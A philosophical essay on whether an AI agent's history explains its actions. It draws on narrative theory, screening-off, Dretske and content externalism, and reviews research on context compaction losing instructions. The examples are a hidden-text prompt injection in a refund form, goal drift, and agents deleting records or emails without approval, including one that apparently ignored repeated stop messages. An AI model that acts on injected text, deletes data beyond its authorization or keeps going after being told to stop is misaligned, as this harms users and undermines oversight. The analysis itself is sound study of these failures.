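Bernard Williams, in *Life as Narrative*, accepts part of this. He argues that we start with simple ideas of a person and of an action, which we can identify without any story. We then use these to form ideas of complex actions, such as building a house, which do require a story. This seems right about MacIntyre's own examples. We can tell that the lecturer is breaking eggs on purpose and that the man at the bus stop is speaking on purpose, but we don't see the point. The more an action depends on other people and on time, the more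 of a story we need to see its point.

### Whether a setting matters only through beliefs about it

Someone who thinks, like Davidson, that reasons are causes can explain the bus-stop stories through the young man's beliefs. In the library story, MacIntyre never asked about ducks, but the remark is intelligible because the young man believes MacIntyre did. It would be just as intelligible if the young man had dreamed the whole encounter. Similarly, a man who gardens to please his wife is still trying to please her even if she secretly hates the garden. On this view, a setting helps to explain an action only through the agent's beliefs about it, and a causal theory of action already includes beliefs.

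MacIntyre agrees that we have to identify the agent's beliefs correctly, but he denies that we can do this without knowing the setting. The spy believes that he is giving a recognition signal, and we can't understand that belief without knowing something about contacts, codes and arranged meetings. For the same reason, MacIntyre rejects a science that first records "behavior" and only later adds intentions, beliefs and settings. Without these, it could record only physical movement.

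This is a good reply, but it supports less than his conclusion. To understand someone who is trying to get tenure, we have to know what tenure is, but not how universities came to grant it. Similarly, the rules and the position on the board can explain a chess move without any history of the rules. The step from "settings have histories" to "explanations are narratives" therefore looks like the weakest in the argument. Some histories do matter. If the gardener and his wife quarreled yesterday, he may be digging to make amends, and to understand him we would have to know about the quarrel, but not the history of marriage.

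The causal theorist's reply can explain why the man tried to please his wife, because that depends on what he believed. But his beliefs alone don't determine what he actually did, because "He is pleasing his wife" is true only if she is pleased.

### Are stories lived or only told?

An explanation that needs history may still not need a story. *Louis Mink, "Postmodernism", and the Vocation of Historiography* (James 2010) describes Mink, an American philosopher of history, as a leading defender of the view that historical narratives are products of the imagination and do not represent the past as it was. MacIntyre quotes Mink's 1970 claim that "Stories are not lived but told." Mink argues that life has no beginnings, middles or ends. It contains hopes, plans and battles, but a hope is unfulfilled or a battle decisive only in a story that someone tells afterwards.

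MacIntyre concedes that we can call a hope unfulfilled only in retrospect, but argues that people do this in life as well as in books. Andromache did not need Homer to tell Hector's story before she could grieve for him. Against Mink's claim that life has no endings, MacIntyre points to death. He admits that we can argue about whether the Roman republic ended with Caesar's death, the battle of Philippi or the founding of the principate, but thinks that all these answers imply that it did end. When he tries to imagine human actions without any narrative order, the best he can come up with is something like Samuel Johnson's jumbled travel notes from France, which read like scattered pieces of a story.

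MacIntyre's remark about death isn't a strong reply, because a life can end without having had the shape of a story. Mink could also say that the dispute over the Roman republic supports him, since the right date depends on which history one is writing. MacIntyre has a better answer elsewhere in the chapter, where he points out that people act in light of a future they hope for or fear. The man at the desk has connected his sentence to his book, and his book to his career, before any biographer writes about him.

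Williams distinguishes stories about nature from stories about complex human actions. The mountains of the Auvergne have their shape because they used to be volcanoes, and this was true before anyone told the story. With complex human actions, what makes a story a good one can't be wholly independent of telling, partly because the people involved tell themselves what they are doing. Mink also wanted to hold on to truth, and *Louis Mink's Linguistic Turn* (Vann, 1987) describes his effort to reconcile a form of relativism with the claim that histories are in some sense true.

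The retailer's case has both elements. The chain from the full archive to the note to the 412 deletions existed before anyone described it. But an account could begin on Thursday with the note, in spring when the company granted the permission, or on the day someone set the approval limit at 500. All three accounts could be accurate, and each would make a different party look responsible.

### Whether a story explains or only satisfies

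Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, asks whether a story conveys any understanding that the same information in another form would not. The philosopher Noël Carroll thinks that stories explain by tracing causes. E. M. Forster's example fits this view. Adding "of grief" to "The king died and then the queen died" explains the queen's death by giving its cause.

Velleman thinks a story is instead defined by the sequence of emotions it leads its audience through. The sequence starts with an unstable emotion, such as fear or puzzlement, and ends with one that can last, such as grief or relief. In an example he takes from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident, because the murder makes us indignant and his death gratifies our indignation. At the end of a story, the audience has a settled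 attitude to the events as a whole, which is one kind of understanding, but it may still not know why they happened.

Velleman warns that people confuse the two. The story of Oedipus depends on an absurd number of coincidences, but we know what it is like to be undone by our own efforts, so the plot seems to make sense and we stop asking questions. He therefore advises philosophers of law to think twice before celebrating storytelling in court.

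This is less damaging to MacIntyre than it may seem. Velleman calls the idea of a plot without causality absurd, and he says listeners can avoid the confusion. The spy story at the bus stop explains the remark by supplying a purpose and a belief, not by satisfying anyone's feelings, and a dry list of the same facts would explain it equally well. But then the story explains the remark for the reason Carroll gave. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, discusses historical sciences such as evolutionary history and likewise identifies narrative explanations by their causal properties.

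Velleman's warning suggests checking any account of an incident by rewriting it as a dated list of events and causes and seeing whether the list still answers the question. "The agent wrote itself a careless note and five days later the note led it to ruin" has some of the appeal of Oedipus. Its list would contain the archive error, the note, the larger archive, the loading of the note and the delete call. This story passes because the list explains why the agent deleted the records rather than archiving them. "The machine finally turned on its owners" would fail because nothing in the list corresponds to "finally" or "turned on".

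### The unity of a whole life

MacIntyre also claims that a human life is unified by being a single narrative, from birth to death, in which a person searches for the good. He connects this to accountability. Calling the prisoner of the Château d'If and the Count of Monte Cristo the same man means that we can reasonably ask him for a story that explains how he became so different. MacIntyre holds that narrative, intelligibility, accountability and personal identity all presuppose one another.

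Williams objects that mutual presupposition doesn't explain anything. We have to know roughly what a penny is to recognize a story about one, and we likewise need some prior idea of a person's life to recognize the story of one. He also criticizes MacIntyre's use of Thomas Becket, the archbishop who fell out with King Henry II. Medieval writers told Becket's life as that of a saint, an Icelandic saga presented him as a hero, and the historian David Knowles wrote his life as a tragedy, which MacIntyre considers the correct version. Williams argues that even if Knowles is right, we learn nothing from this about how Becket lived. Becket did not make decisions by asking how to continue a tragedy, and a living person's ending, unlike that of a character in a novel, is not already fixed.

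The argument about the gardener doesn't depend on any of this. We can use his marriage and the time of year to explain why he is digging, even if his life doesn't form a story, as Galen Strawson and other critics would insist.

### Which premises carry over to an AI agent

By MacIntyre's standard, an AI agent performs no actions in the full sense, because he reserves accountability for human beings. He did not have such systems in mind when he published *After Virtue* in 1981. Some later writers have applied his ideas to language models. *When the Answer Arrives Early*, a newsletter essay, uses his account of tradition to argue that a model can fluently reproduce an inherited debate without taking a contested position in it. The essay is about what models contribute to a tradition, and it leaves open how far his argument about explanation applies to agents.

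One way to find out is to move the duck to the retailer. Suppose that a customer asks its customer-service agent about a refund, and the agent replies with the Latin name of the common wild duck. There are counterparts to all three of MacIntyre's stories:

- The scaffold has mixed in a question from another customer, who is writing a school essay about ducks.
- Someone in marketing has added an instruction to open conversations with a surprising fact.
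- An attacker has hidden text in the refund form that tells the agent to send this sentence, as a signal that the injection worked.

It is also possible that none of these stories is true and the sentence was an unlikely random draw. As at the bus stop, which story is true determines whether the agent was answering, making small talk or obeying an attacker, and where the staff should look for a remedy. None of the stories requires the agent to have a life. The causal theorist can add that each story affected the reply only through text in the agent's input, just as the young man's history affected him only through what he believed.

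The premise about settings also holds for the deletions. "Inactive customer" means something only in a business that has decided how long a customer must go without buying anything to count as inactive. The setting's history matters too, because someone who reads "Archive full" without knowing about Friday's change can't tell that the agent acted on outdated information.

The order of intentions applies less neatly to an agent. The man at the desk is the one who wants tenure, so his short-term and long-term intentions belong to the same person. The agent calls a tool to clear out inactive customers' records, and it may have no further purpose of its own. The company wants the records cleared, perhaps to save money or to comply with a privacy law, but the agent's input need not mention either reason. Similarly, to explain why a hired gardener is digging where he was told to, we have to refer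 to the householder's plans, which the gardener may not know. MacIntyre allows for this when he says that each of us plays a minor part in other people's dramas, but he assumes that everyone is also the main character in his own.

An agent can also have a history without having a life story. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define an agent as a system whose actions and goals are always influenced by its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its external environment, and whose actions influence all three in turn. They judged that the language models of the time did not yet qualify. But their definition does not require the history to form a single story from beginning to end, only that the system can still draw on it, as the retailer's agent could draw on Thursday's note.

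MacIntyre's claim about the unity of a life has no such obvious counterpart for an AI agent. It concerns someone who is born, dies, and may have to answer at fifty for what he did at twenty. The retailer's two agents run on the same model, and neither has a birth or a death in any ordinary sense. We can ask the agent to account for the deletions, but an answer alone doesn't make it accountable for them. According to *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, an action has to stand in the right relation to the agent as well as to a norm, and it is unclear whether Tuesday's run stands in that relation to whatever replies on Wednesday. The staff do know whom to ask about the permission, because someone at the company granted it in spring.

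## Whether the past explains anything that the present state does not

In each of the duck stories, earlier events affected the reply only through text in the agent's input. If that is true of everything an agent does, an investigator who has the model and the input may not need the history.

### The screening-off argument

Let *c* be the context at some step and θ the model's weights (*x*ₜ and *w* in the loop described earlier), *a* the agent's next action, and *h* everything that happened to the agent before that step. The model computes its distribution π_θ(*a* | *c*) without taking *h* as an input, so for any earlier history

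P(*a* | θ, *c*, *h*) = P(*a* | θ, *c*) = π_θ(*a* | *c*)

The weights and the context screen off the history: once we know them, learning about the history doesn't change the probability of the action. The case against needing history then runs as follows:

1. Given θ and *c*, the history makes no difference to the probability of the agent's next action.
2. Only present causes explain an action, so an earlier event that makes no difference once we know the present state is not part of the explanation.
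3. Therefore the history does not explain the action, though it may explain how the context came about.

Premise 1 describes how the software works. Premise 2 is a philosophical claim, and a much older debate about human psychology concerns a similar one. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) discusses a principle that he says guides much of psychology. According to the principle, a person and an atom-for-atom replica of that person must share any property that explains the behavior of either, which excludes facts about the past. A man who saw the Watergate hearings on television remembers them, while his replica only seems to. Both will describe the hearings in the same way, so a psychologist needs only the memory trace that they share. Similarly, Jones's belief that there is no greatest prime number explains his answer to an exam question. He would have given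 the same answer if whoever told him had only been guessing.

The principle fits agents better than people, who can't be copied atom for atom. Anyone with access to θ and *c* can copy both, and the copy has the same distribution over next actions.

But Stich argues that the principle conflicts with many of our ordinary explanations by belief and desire, perhaps most of them. He believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him would say the same, but it has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false. Stich argues that two beliefs can't be the same if one is true and the other false, so he and his replica have different beliefs, and the principle doesn't allow either belief to explain what they say. Someone who relies on the principle to dismiss the agent's history may therefore also have to give up explanations such as "It believed that the archive was full", at least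 in the ordinary sense of "believed".

### What has to count as the present state

The equation holds only if θ and *c* include everything that affects the model's output. Even then it gives only a probability, and the history can't explain the random draw either. An investigator with the random seed and sampling settings may be able to reproduce the draw.

Some of the relevant state is outside the context. The scaffold might switch to a cheaper model after a certain number of calls, and an investigator would then have to count the number of calls made so far as part of the present state. The equation also covers only one step. Suppose the agent's next action is to check how much space the archive has. The result depends on whether an engineer enlarged the archive on Friday, even if nothing in *c* mentions it. Friday's work doesn't affect the chance that the agent will check, but it does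 affect the chance that the agent will delete something a step later. To screen off the history for the rest of the run, we would have to add the current state of every system the agent can reach.

A developer may also update the weights while the agent is in use, for example by training the model on its own earlier runs. Past events then affect θ as well as *c*. The equation still holds for the current weights, but someone who tests last month's version may get a different probability.

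None of this refutes premise 1. It does mean that the "present state" is much larger than the text on an investigator's screen.

### Three histories with the same context

In another invented example, the retailer's agent is working through a list of old customer records. The scaffold has replaced the first part of the run with a summary to save space. The context contains this summary, the remaining records and the descriptions of the archive and delete tools, and nothing in it forbids deletion. With this context, the agent has a 0.30 chance of deleting the next batch. If the context had also contained the sentence "Never delete customer records", the chance would have been 0.02.

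The same context, word for word, could have come about in three ways:

- Nobody ever told the agent not to delete records.
- A manager gave the ban at the start, and the summary left it out, as has happened with real agents.
- A manager gave the ban, and an intruder who had access to the scaffold's files removed it.

The context is a function of the history, *c* = *f*(*h*). This function is lossy, meaning it discards information, so different histories can produce the same context. Because the model receives only *f*(*h*), the chance of deletion is 0.30 in all three cases.

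For the same reason, the staff can't work backward from the deletion to the history. Suppose that after reading the context they think it 90% likely that nobody gave the ban, 8% likely that the summary dropped it, and 2% likely that an intruder removed it. The agent then deletes the batch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the summary dropped the ban is now

(0.30 × 0.08) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.02) = 0.024 / 0.30 = 0.08

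The staff could run the agent on the same context a thousand times and get about 300 deletions without learning what is missing from that context. To find that out, they need other evidence, such as the manager's original message, the full transcript from before the summary, or a log of changes to the scaffold's files.

Who is to blame depends on the answer. If nobody issued the ban, whoever wrote the instructions omitted it, and the agent did nothing they had prohibited. If the summary dropped the ban, the manager gave the right instruction, and the people who built or configured the summarizing step are at fault. If an intruder removed it, the retailer has a security breach and should check what else the intruder changed.

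It also matters for the remedy. Suppose the manager now puts the ban at the start of every job, but the summarizing drops it in half of all jobs before the agent gets to the deletions, and the intruder still has access and removes it every time.

| What happened to the ban | Chance of deletion this time | Chance in later jobs, with the ban at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave it | 0.30 | 0.02 |
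| The summary left it out | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16 |
| An intruder removed it | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So the history doesn't change a prediction of the agent's next action, but it does change predictions about later jobs. Those jobs depend on how the scaffold works now and what the intruder can access now, as a defender of the screening-off argument can point out. But neither fact is in θ or *c*, and the staff would probably discover them by finding out what happened to the ban.

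### Whether only present causes explain

The defender can also repeat the reply about Thursday's note, that the history explains why the ban was missing, which is a different event from the deletion. But almost any intermediate cause screens off what came before it. Even within a single step, the model turns the context into internal activations, and then into scores for the possible next pieces of text. Once we know these scores, knowing the context or the weights doesn't change the probability of what the model writes next. If causes that are screened off can't explain an action, then the context doesn't explain the deletion either, and only the final scores do. We would similarly have to stop citing the drought in Lipton's famine once we knew how little food there was. People don't explain famines that way, so premise 2 seems too strong.

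The defender could weaken it by saying that "present" means the start of the current step. This is a sensible boundary for an engineer who can retrain the model or filter its input. Someone who maintains the summarizing software has an equally good reason to start earlier, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either starting point. It specifies the information needed to predict the next action, which is not the same as the information needed to explain it.

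The past also determines which questions are worth asking. "Why did the agent delete the records when the manager had told it not to?" makes sense only if the manager gave that instruction. Someone who has only the agent's context can't tell whether the summary dropped the instruction or nobody gave it, and so can't tell whether there is anything to explain.

### Triggering and structuring causes

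If earlier events do help to explain an action, they may do so differently from the text that prompts it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which set off a behavior, from structuring causes, which earlier set up the system so that the trigger has that effect. Dretske writes in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* that moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming conditions are its structuring causes.

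At the retailer, the same request triggered archiving one Tuesday and deletion the next, because Thursday's note had changed how the agent would respond to it. Writing the note was therefore a structuring cause of the deletions, as was the training that had made the model likely to follow such notes. Dropping the ban from a summary is also a structuring cause, because a list of old records then triggers a deletion with probability 0.30 instead of 0.02.

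Dretske wanted to use the distinction to show that what an animal represents can explain what it does, even though electrical and chemical events trigger its movements. Suppose a bird gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly and avoids monarchs from then on. Some state in its brain responds to monarchs, and learning has given that state control over the bird's movements because of this response. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the bird's brain now works as it does.

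*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common objection to Dretske, that he explained why a type of state causes a type of movement but not how what the state represents matters in each single case, which is what we wanted to know. The paper argues that his account can be extended to single cases. With agents, part of the gap would remain anyway, because of the random draw.

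### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have long accepted that one behavior can have several explanations that don't compete. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. He had studied black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells away from their nests. One can ask what it is about a shell that makes a gull pick it up, and also what good this does. It protects the nest, because predators find a nest more easily if there are shells beside it. Someone who knew everything about the gull's brain would still have to study the predators to learn this.

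In "Machine behaviour" (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying AI systems with the same four questions. The paper is older than today's agents, but the questions apply to them easily:

- **Mechanism:** The note and the model's trained tendencies made a delete call likely.
- **Development:** The developer trained the model to follow such notes, and Thursday's run wrote this one.
- **Function:** An agent that keeps notes doesn't have to repeat steps that failed before, which saves the retailer time.
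- **Evolution:** Developers copy designs that work, and memory stores may have spread from one scaffold to another in this way.

The screening-off argument concerns only the mechanism. Its defender may accept that history answers the other questions, and could still insist that only the mechanism explains the action. The disagreement is then largely about which of these answers should be called an "explanation of the action", and an investigator may need all of them.

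### Explanations that hold across many details

Jackson and Pettit, in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), criticize the assumption that a finer-grained explanation is always better, other things being equal. That assumption may also make the screening-off argument seem attractive, because θ and *c* are much more precise than "The summary dropped the ban." In Jackson and Pettit's example, someone heats water in a sealed glass container until the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke it, but because the water was boiling, other molecules would have broken it if those had not. If we mention only the molecules that did it, we leave out that the glass was going to crack anyway.

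On their account, something can be causally relevant without itself producing the effect. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2* (2003), which assesses their ideas, distinguishes causal efficacy, causal relevance and explanatory relevance in their model. The molecules are causally efficacious, and the boiling is causally relevant because it ensures that there will be molecules to produce the effect.

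An explanation of an agent's actions may not need the exact wording of the summary it was given. Suppose a retailer's agent deletes records on 40 nights, with a different context each time. An investigator could explain each deletion by that night's context and the model's weights, but would end up with 40 long explanations. The fact that the summary omitted the ban on deleting records explains all 40 deletions, and would still explain them if the summary had been worded differently.

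The defender can also explain the deletions briefly by saying that none of the 40 contexts contained a ban. This is a fact about the present, and it may be enough to explain any one deletion. But it doesn't explain why the agent keeps deleting records at a company where the manager forbids it every night. To explain that, we need to know what happens to the ban between the manager's message and the model's input.

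Leaving out detail doesn't always improve an explanation. Clarke argues in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that philosophers only seem to agree that abstract explanations are better, because they mean four different kinds of abstractness. If 35 of the 40 deletions happened when a customer had asked the retailer to erase their data, the explanation "The summary dropped the ban" would leave out something important.

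### What the agent's states are about

The arguments so far take the agent's internal state as given and concern what else we need to explain the action. Content externalists make the bolder claim that what an internal state is about can depend on things outside the system, including its past. If they are right, two agents in the same internal state could have different beliefs, insofar as agents have beliefs.

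The best-known example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both use the word "water" in the same way and have the same beliefs about how the liquid looks and tastes. Even so, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has used it for.

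Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that other people's use of a word can make a similar difference. A man thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that uses "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. There his belief would be true, and it would not be about arthritis.

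In Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Davidson held that the duplicate would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words, because it had no past in which to learn them. Many people find this absurd, because Swampman would talk and behave just like the original. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) therefore presents the case as a challenge to the theories of Dretske and Ruth Millikan, which also make content depend on history.

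These theories bring in the past to explain how mistakes are possible, a problem Landau and Keren take from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent dogs or horses in bad light, and the person could never mistake a horse for a dog. Millikan answers that the state's function is to respond to dogs, because responding to dogs made it useful in the past. Mistakes are possible because the state can fail at that function. Nicholas Shea takes a middle position, on which Swampman starts without settled content but acquires it by dealing with his surroundings and learning from success and failure.

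In a Twin Earth version of the retailer case, another shop runs the same model, and its agent receives exactly the same input, including the note "Archive full" and a request to clear out customer 1047. The two agents have the same chance of deleting the record, but their archives and customers are different, and the note may be true at one shop and false at the other. This doesn't yet show that the past matters, since each agent's tools connect it to its own shop's archive now. The date of the note is a better example of the past mattering. The note is about the archive as it was on Thursday, because the agent wrote it then, and its words stay the same when an engineer enlarges the archive on Friday.

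### Reference in language models

Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate dispute. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model doesn't need senses for its words to refer. They imagine Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, although he knows almost nothing about him, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks don't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to such a community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the related idea that a model's words can have derivative meaning if the right causal chain connects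 them to the text it learned from, much as a photocopy has meaning because of its original.

Critics think a causal chain isn't enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that even Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, required a speaker to intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen respond to this kind of worry by arguing that the intention can be very slight, since children refer to things without thinking about their speech community. They don't claim to know whether models have it. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the history of the word "Paris" doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas in a conversation. For that we also need to know how training turned patterns in human language into a structure inside the model.

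Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's states can refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and the model's history has given them a function that involves the world. The states can carry this information through the people who wrote the training text. Learning to predict the next word seems to give a model only a function that concerns text. But many developers then train their models on human ratings of their answers, and if the raters reward true answers, the model acquires the function of getting facts right.

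*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example in which whether an output is a mistake depends on how the model was trained. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still gives Warsaw as the capital is doing well if its task is to predict what people write, but is making a mistake if its training rewarded true answers.

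Suppose, in a variation on Swampman, that two models have identical weights, but one was trained to predict text and the other to give true answers. They would answer "Warsaw" equally often, so their training histories make no difference to the screening-off equation. On these historical theories, however, only the model trained to give true answers is getting something wrong. Someone who rejects the theories can say that both are wrong about Poland, because the answer is false whatever the model was trained to do.

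This concerns training history, and it gives much less support to the claim that we need an agent's deployment history. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model can acquire temporary functions from instructions and examples in its context, but that text is part of *c*, so the present state already includes it. The retailer's staff also don't have to decide whether Swampman has thoughts in order to find out when the agent wrote the note and whether it was true at the time.

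## How an agent's context and memory compare with a person's life story

Thursday's note affected Tuesday's deletions only because the scaffold put it back into the model's context. A person who found out on Thursday that the archive was full would have remembered it, perhaps along with who told them, and might have thought of checking again. People also connect such memories into a story about themselves, which MacIntyre thought we need to make sense of what they do. An agent has something like memory, but it works differently, which affects what the agent's history can explain.

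### How the past reaches the present step

An agent's past reaches the model most directly through text still in the context window, which the scaffold keeps word for word. The model may still use this text poorly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long context and perform worse as the input grows. Whoever controls the scaffold can edit the text, including what the agent wrote earlier. In many chat products, a user can also go back to an earlier message and continue from there, and the model then receives nothing from the abandoned exchange.

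When the text approaches the limit, usually at 90 to 95% of the window, the scaffold compacts it. It asks a model, normally the same one, to summarize the work so far, and then starts a new context from the summary. *RECAP* (2026) quotes one such request, for "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task." At each compaction, the scaffold in that paper keeps the original task prompt, the new summary and the agent's latest action with its result, and drops everything else. In OpenCode, the open-source scaffold that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaces the task prompt as well, so a rule in that prompt survives only if the model repeats it in each summary.

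With a memory store, the agent or a user must write a note, and the scaffold must later load it, either every time or when a search picks it out. Either step can fail. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, describes a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks about meal planning four sessions later. The allergy may be in the store and still not reach the model. A note also leaves out most of the circumstances in which the agent wrote it. Thursday's note contained an instruction but not the error message behind it, and anyone with access to the file could have changed the wording without any sign of the change reaching the model.

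Some of the text may come from other agents, as when an agent hands its notes to a successor. The successor gets what the first agent chose to write down, and both the first agent and whoever runs the channel between them can alter the notes.

The weights keep general tendencies and many facts from training, but usually no one can look up which event the model learned them from. If the developer trained the next version on Thursday's transcript, a very large number of weights would change slightly, and the effect of that one event would be hard to remove.

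### Instructions lost in compaction

Salle and colleagues measured what compaction removes, using recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but not read. The task prompt contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A separate model judged which rules each summary still contained. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

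The agents' scores fell much less. The GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average when the scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and two or fewer when it compacted at 380,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at both thresholds, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at the lower threshold on a benchmark about replicating research papers, compared with about 0.60 at higher ones. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread its work from files on disk, while the rules existed only in the context. Checking only whether the agent finished the job would therefore not reveal that it had lost the rules.

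The experiment covered two ProgramBench tasks with two runs per setting, so the exact proportion could differ elsewhere. But a similar pattern appeared in real sessions between users and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study instructions of this kind, which they call side constraints. A side constraint, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", restricts how the agent may pursue a task without changing its goal. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into 50 long contexts for each of three kinds of session (chats, tool use and web research). On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. In tool-use sessions, the summaries kept about 90% when contexts were only 10,000 tokens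 long, but this share fell as the contexts grew, while the summaries stayed about the same length. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of these. When a separate program copied constraints out of the conversation and added them after the summary, over 90% of the inserted ones were kept.

A lost constraint doesn't always change what an agent does, because the model may behave well anyway. Wang and colleagues allow for this with a measure called effective retention:

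ER = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*c*₂ − *c*₀)

Here *c*₁ is how often the model complies after compaction, *c*₀ is how often it complies with a full history that never contained the constraint, and *c*₂ is how often it complies when the constraint comes right after the summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies 67% of the time after compaction, 60% without the constraint, and 95% with a fresh reminder. Then ER = 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.2. Most of the 67% comes from the model's training and very little from the user's request, which we couldn't tell from the compliance rate alone.

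Compaction can also remove what an agent has just learned. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents whose summaries compress the latest findings so heavily that the agents have to rediscover them.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her email inbox. In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she reports that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. It then started deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She ran to her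 computer to stop it.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it "reportedly tried to delete" them. Before the incident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed something and had not yet worked out that part of the explanation.

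Compaction also can't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, if she sent those messages after the compaction. The scaffold may not have passed them to the model while a command was running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshots are consistent with both explanations.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the case. They told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox, but not to act until the user approved. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

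| | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%). The sessions are not 100 independent trials, because they came from 20 random seeds with five different continuation messages each. But the comparison with the restated constraint used the same summaries and the same inbox, so it is good evidence that omitting the constraint helped cause many of the deletions.

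Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, although nobody has published the summary that her agent worked from. But it is incomplete, because most of Wang and colleagues' agents that lost the constraint deleted nothing, and some deleted emails despite a reminder. We would also need to know what in the model or the rest of its input made deletion likely.

### Drift while the instruction is still there

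An agent can also move away from a goal that is still in its context. *Technical Report* (2025) measures this "goal drift" in language model agents over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to pursue something else. This seems to be partly because agents become more likely to continue patterns from earlier in the context as it gets longer.

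Newer agents resist such pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent ones mostly kept to this goal. But when they received a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted from it, they often continued the drift.

Nobody had removed the goal, so comparing the summary with the original instruction would not reveal this problem. An investigator would have to look at the earlier behavior in the context and at which agent produced it. A person who takes over a colleague's half-finished work may also pick up the colleague's habits, but can usually remember whose they were.

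### Human memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory. Working memory holds a small amount of information while we use it, such as a phone number we are about to dial. In 1972 Endel Tulving separated semantic memory, which is general knowledge, from episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's past. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it, but someone who has visited Paris may remember the trip as something that happened to them. Tulving later argued that episodic memory involves an awareness of oneself in time, which he called autonoetic consciousness.

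Autobiographical memory combines memories of events with general knowledge about one's own life. In a 2000 paper, Martin Conway and Christopher Pleydell-Pearce described it as having three levels: periods of life ("when I worked at the shop"), general events ("the Tuesday clean-ups") and details of single occasions. On their account, we construct a memory from these levels each time we remember something, rather than retrieving a finished recording, and our current goals influence what we include.

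| Kind of memory | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context window | The window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens word for word |
| Semantic | Weights, and facts in a memory store | Other people can inspect and replace the stored facts |
| Episodic | Transcript, or a note about an earlier run | The model reads a description, which anyone could have written |
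| Autobiographical | Standing description of the agent, with selected notes | Its operators often write the description |

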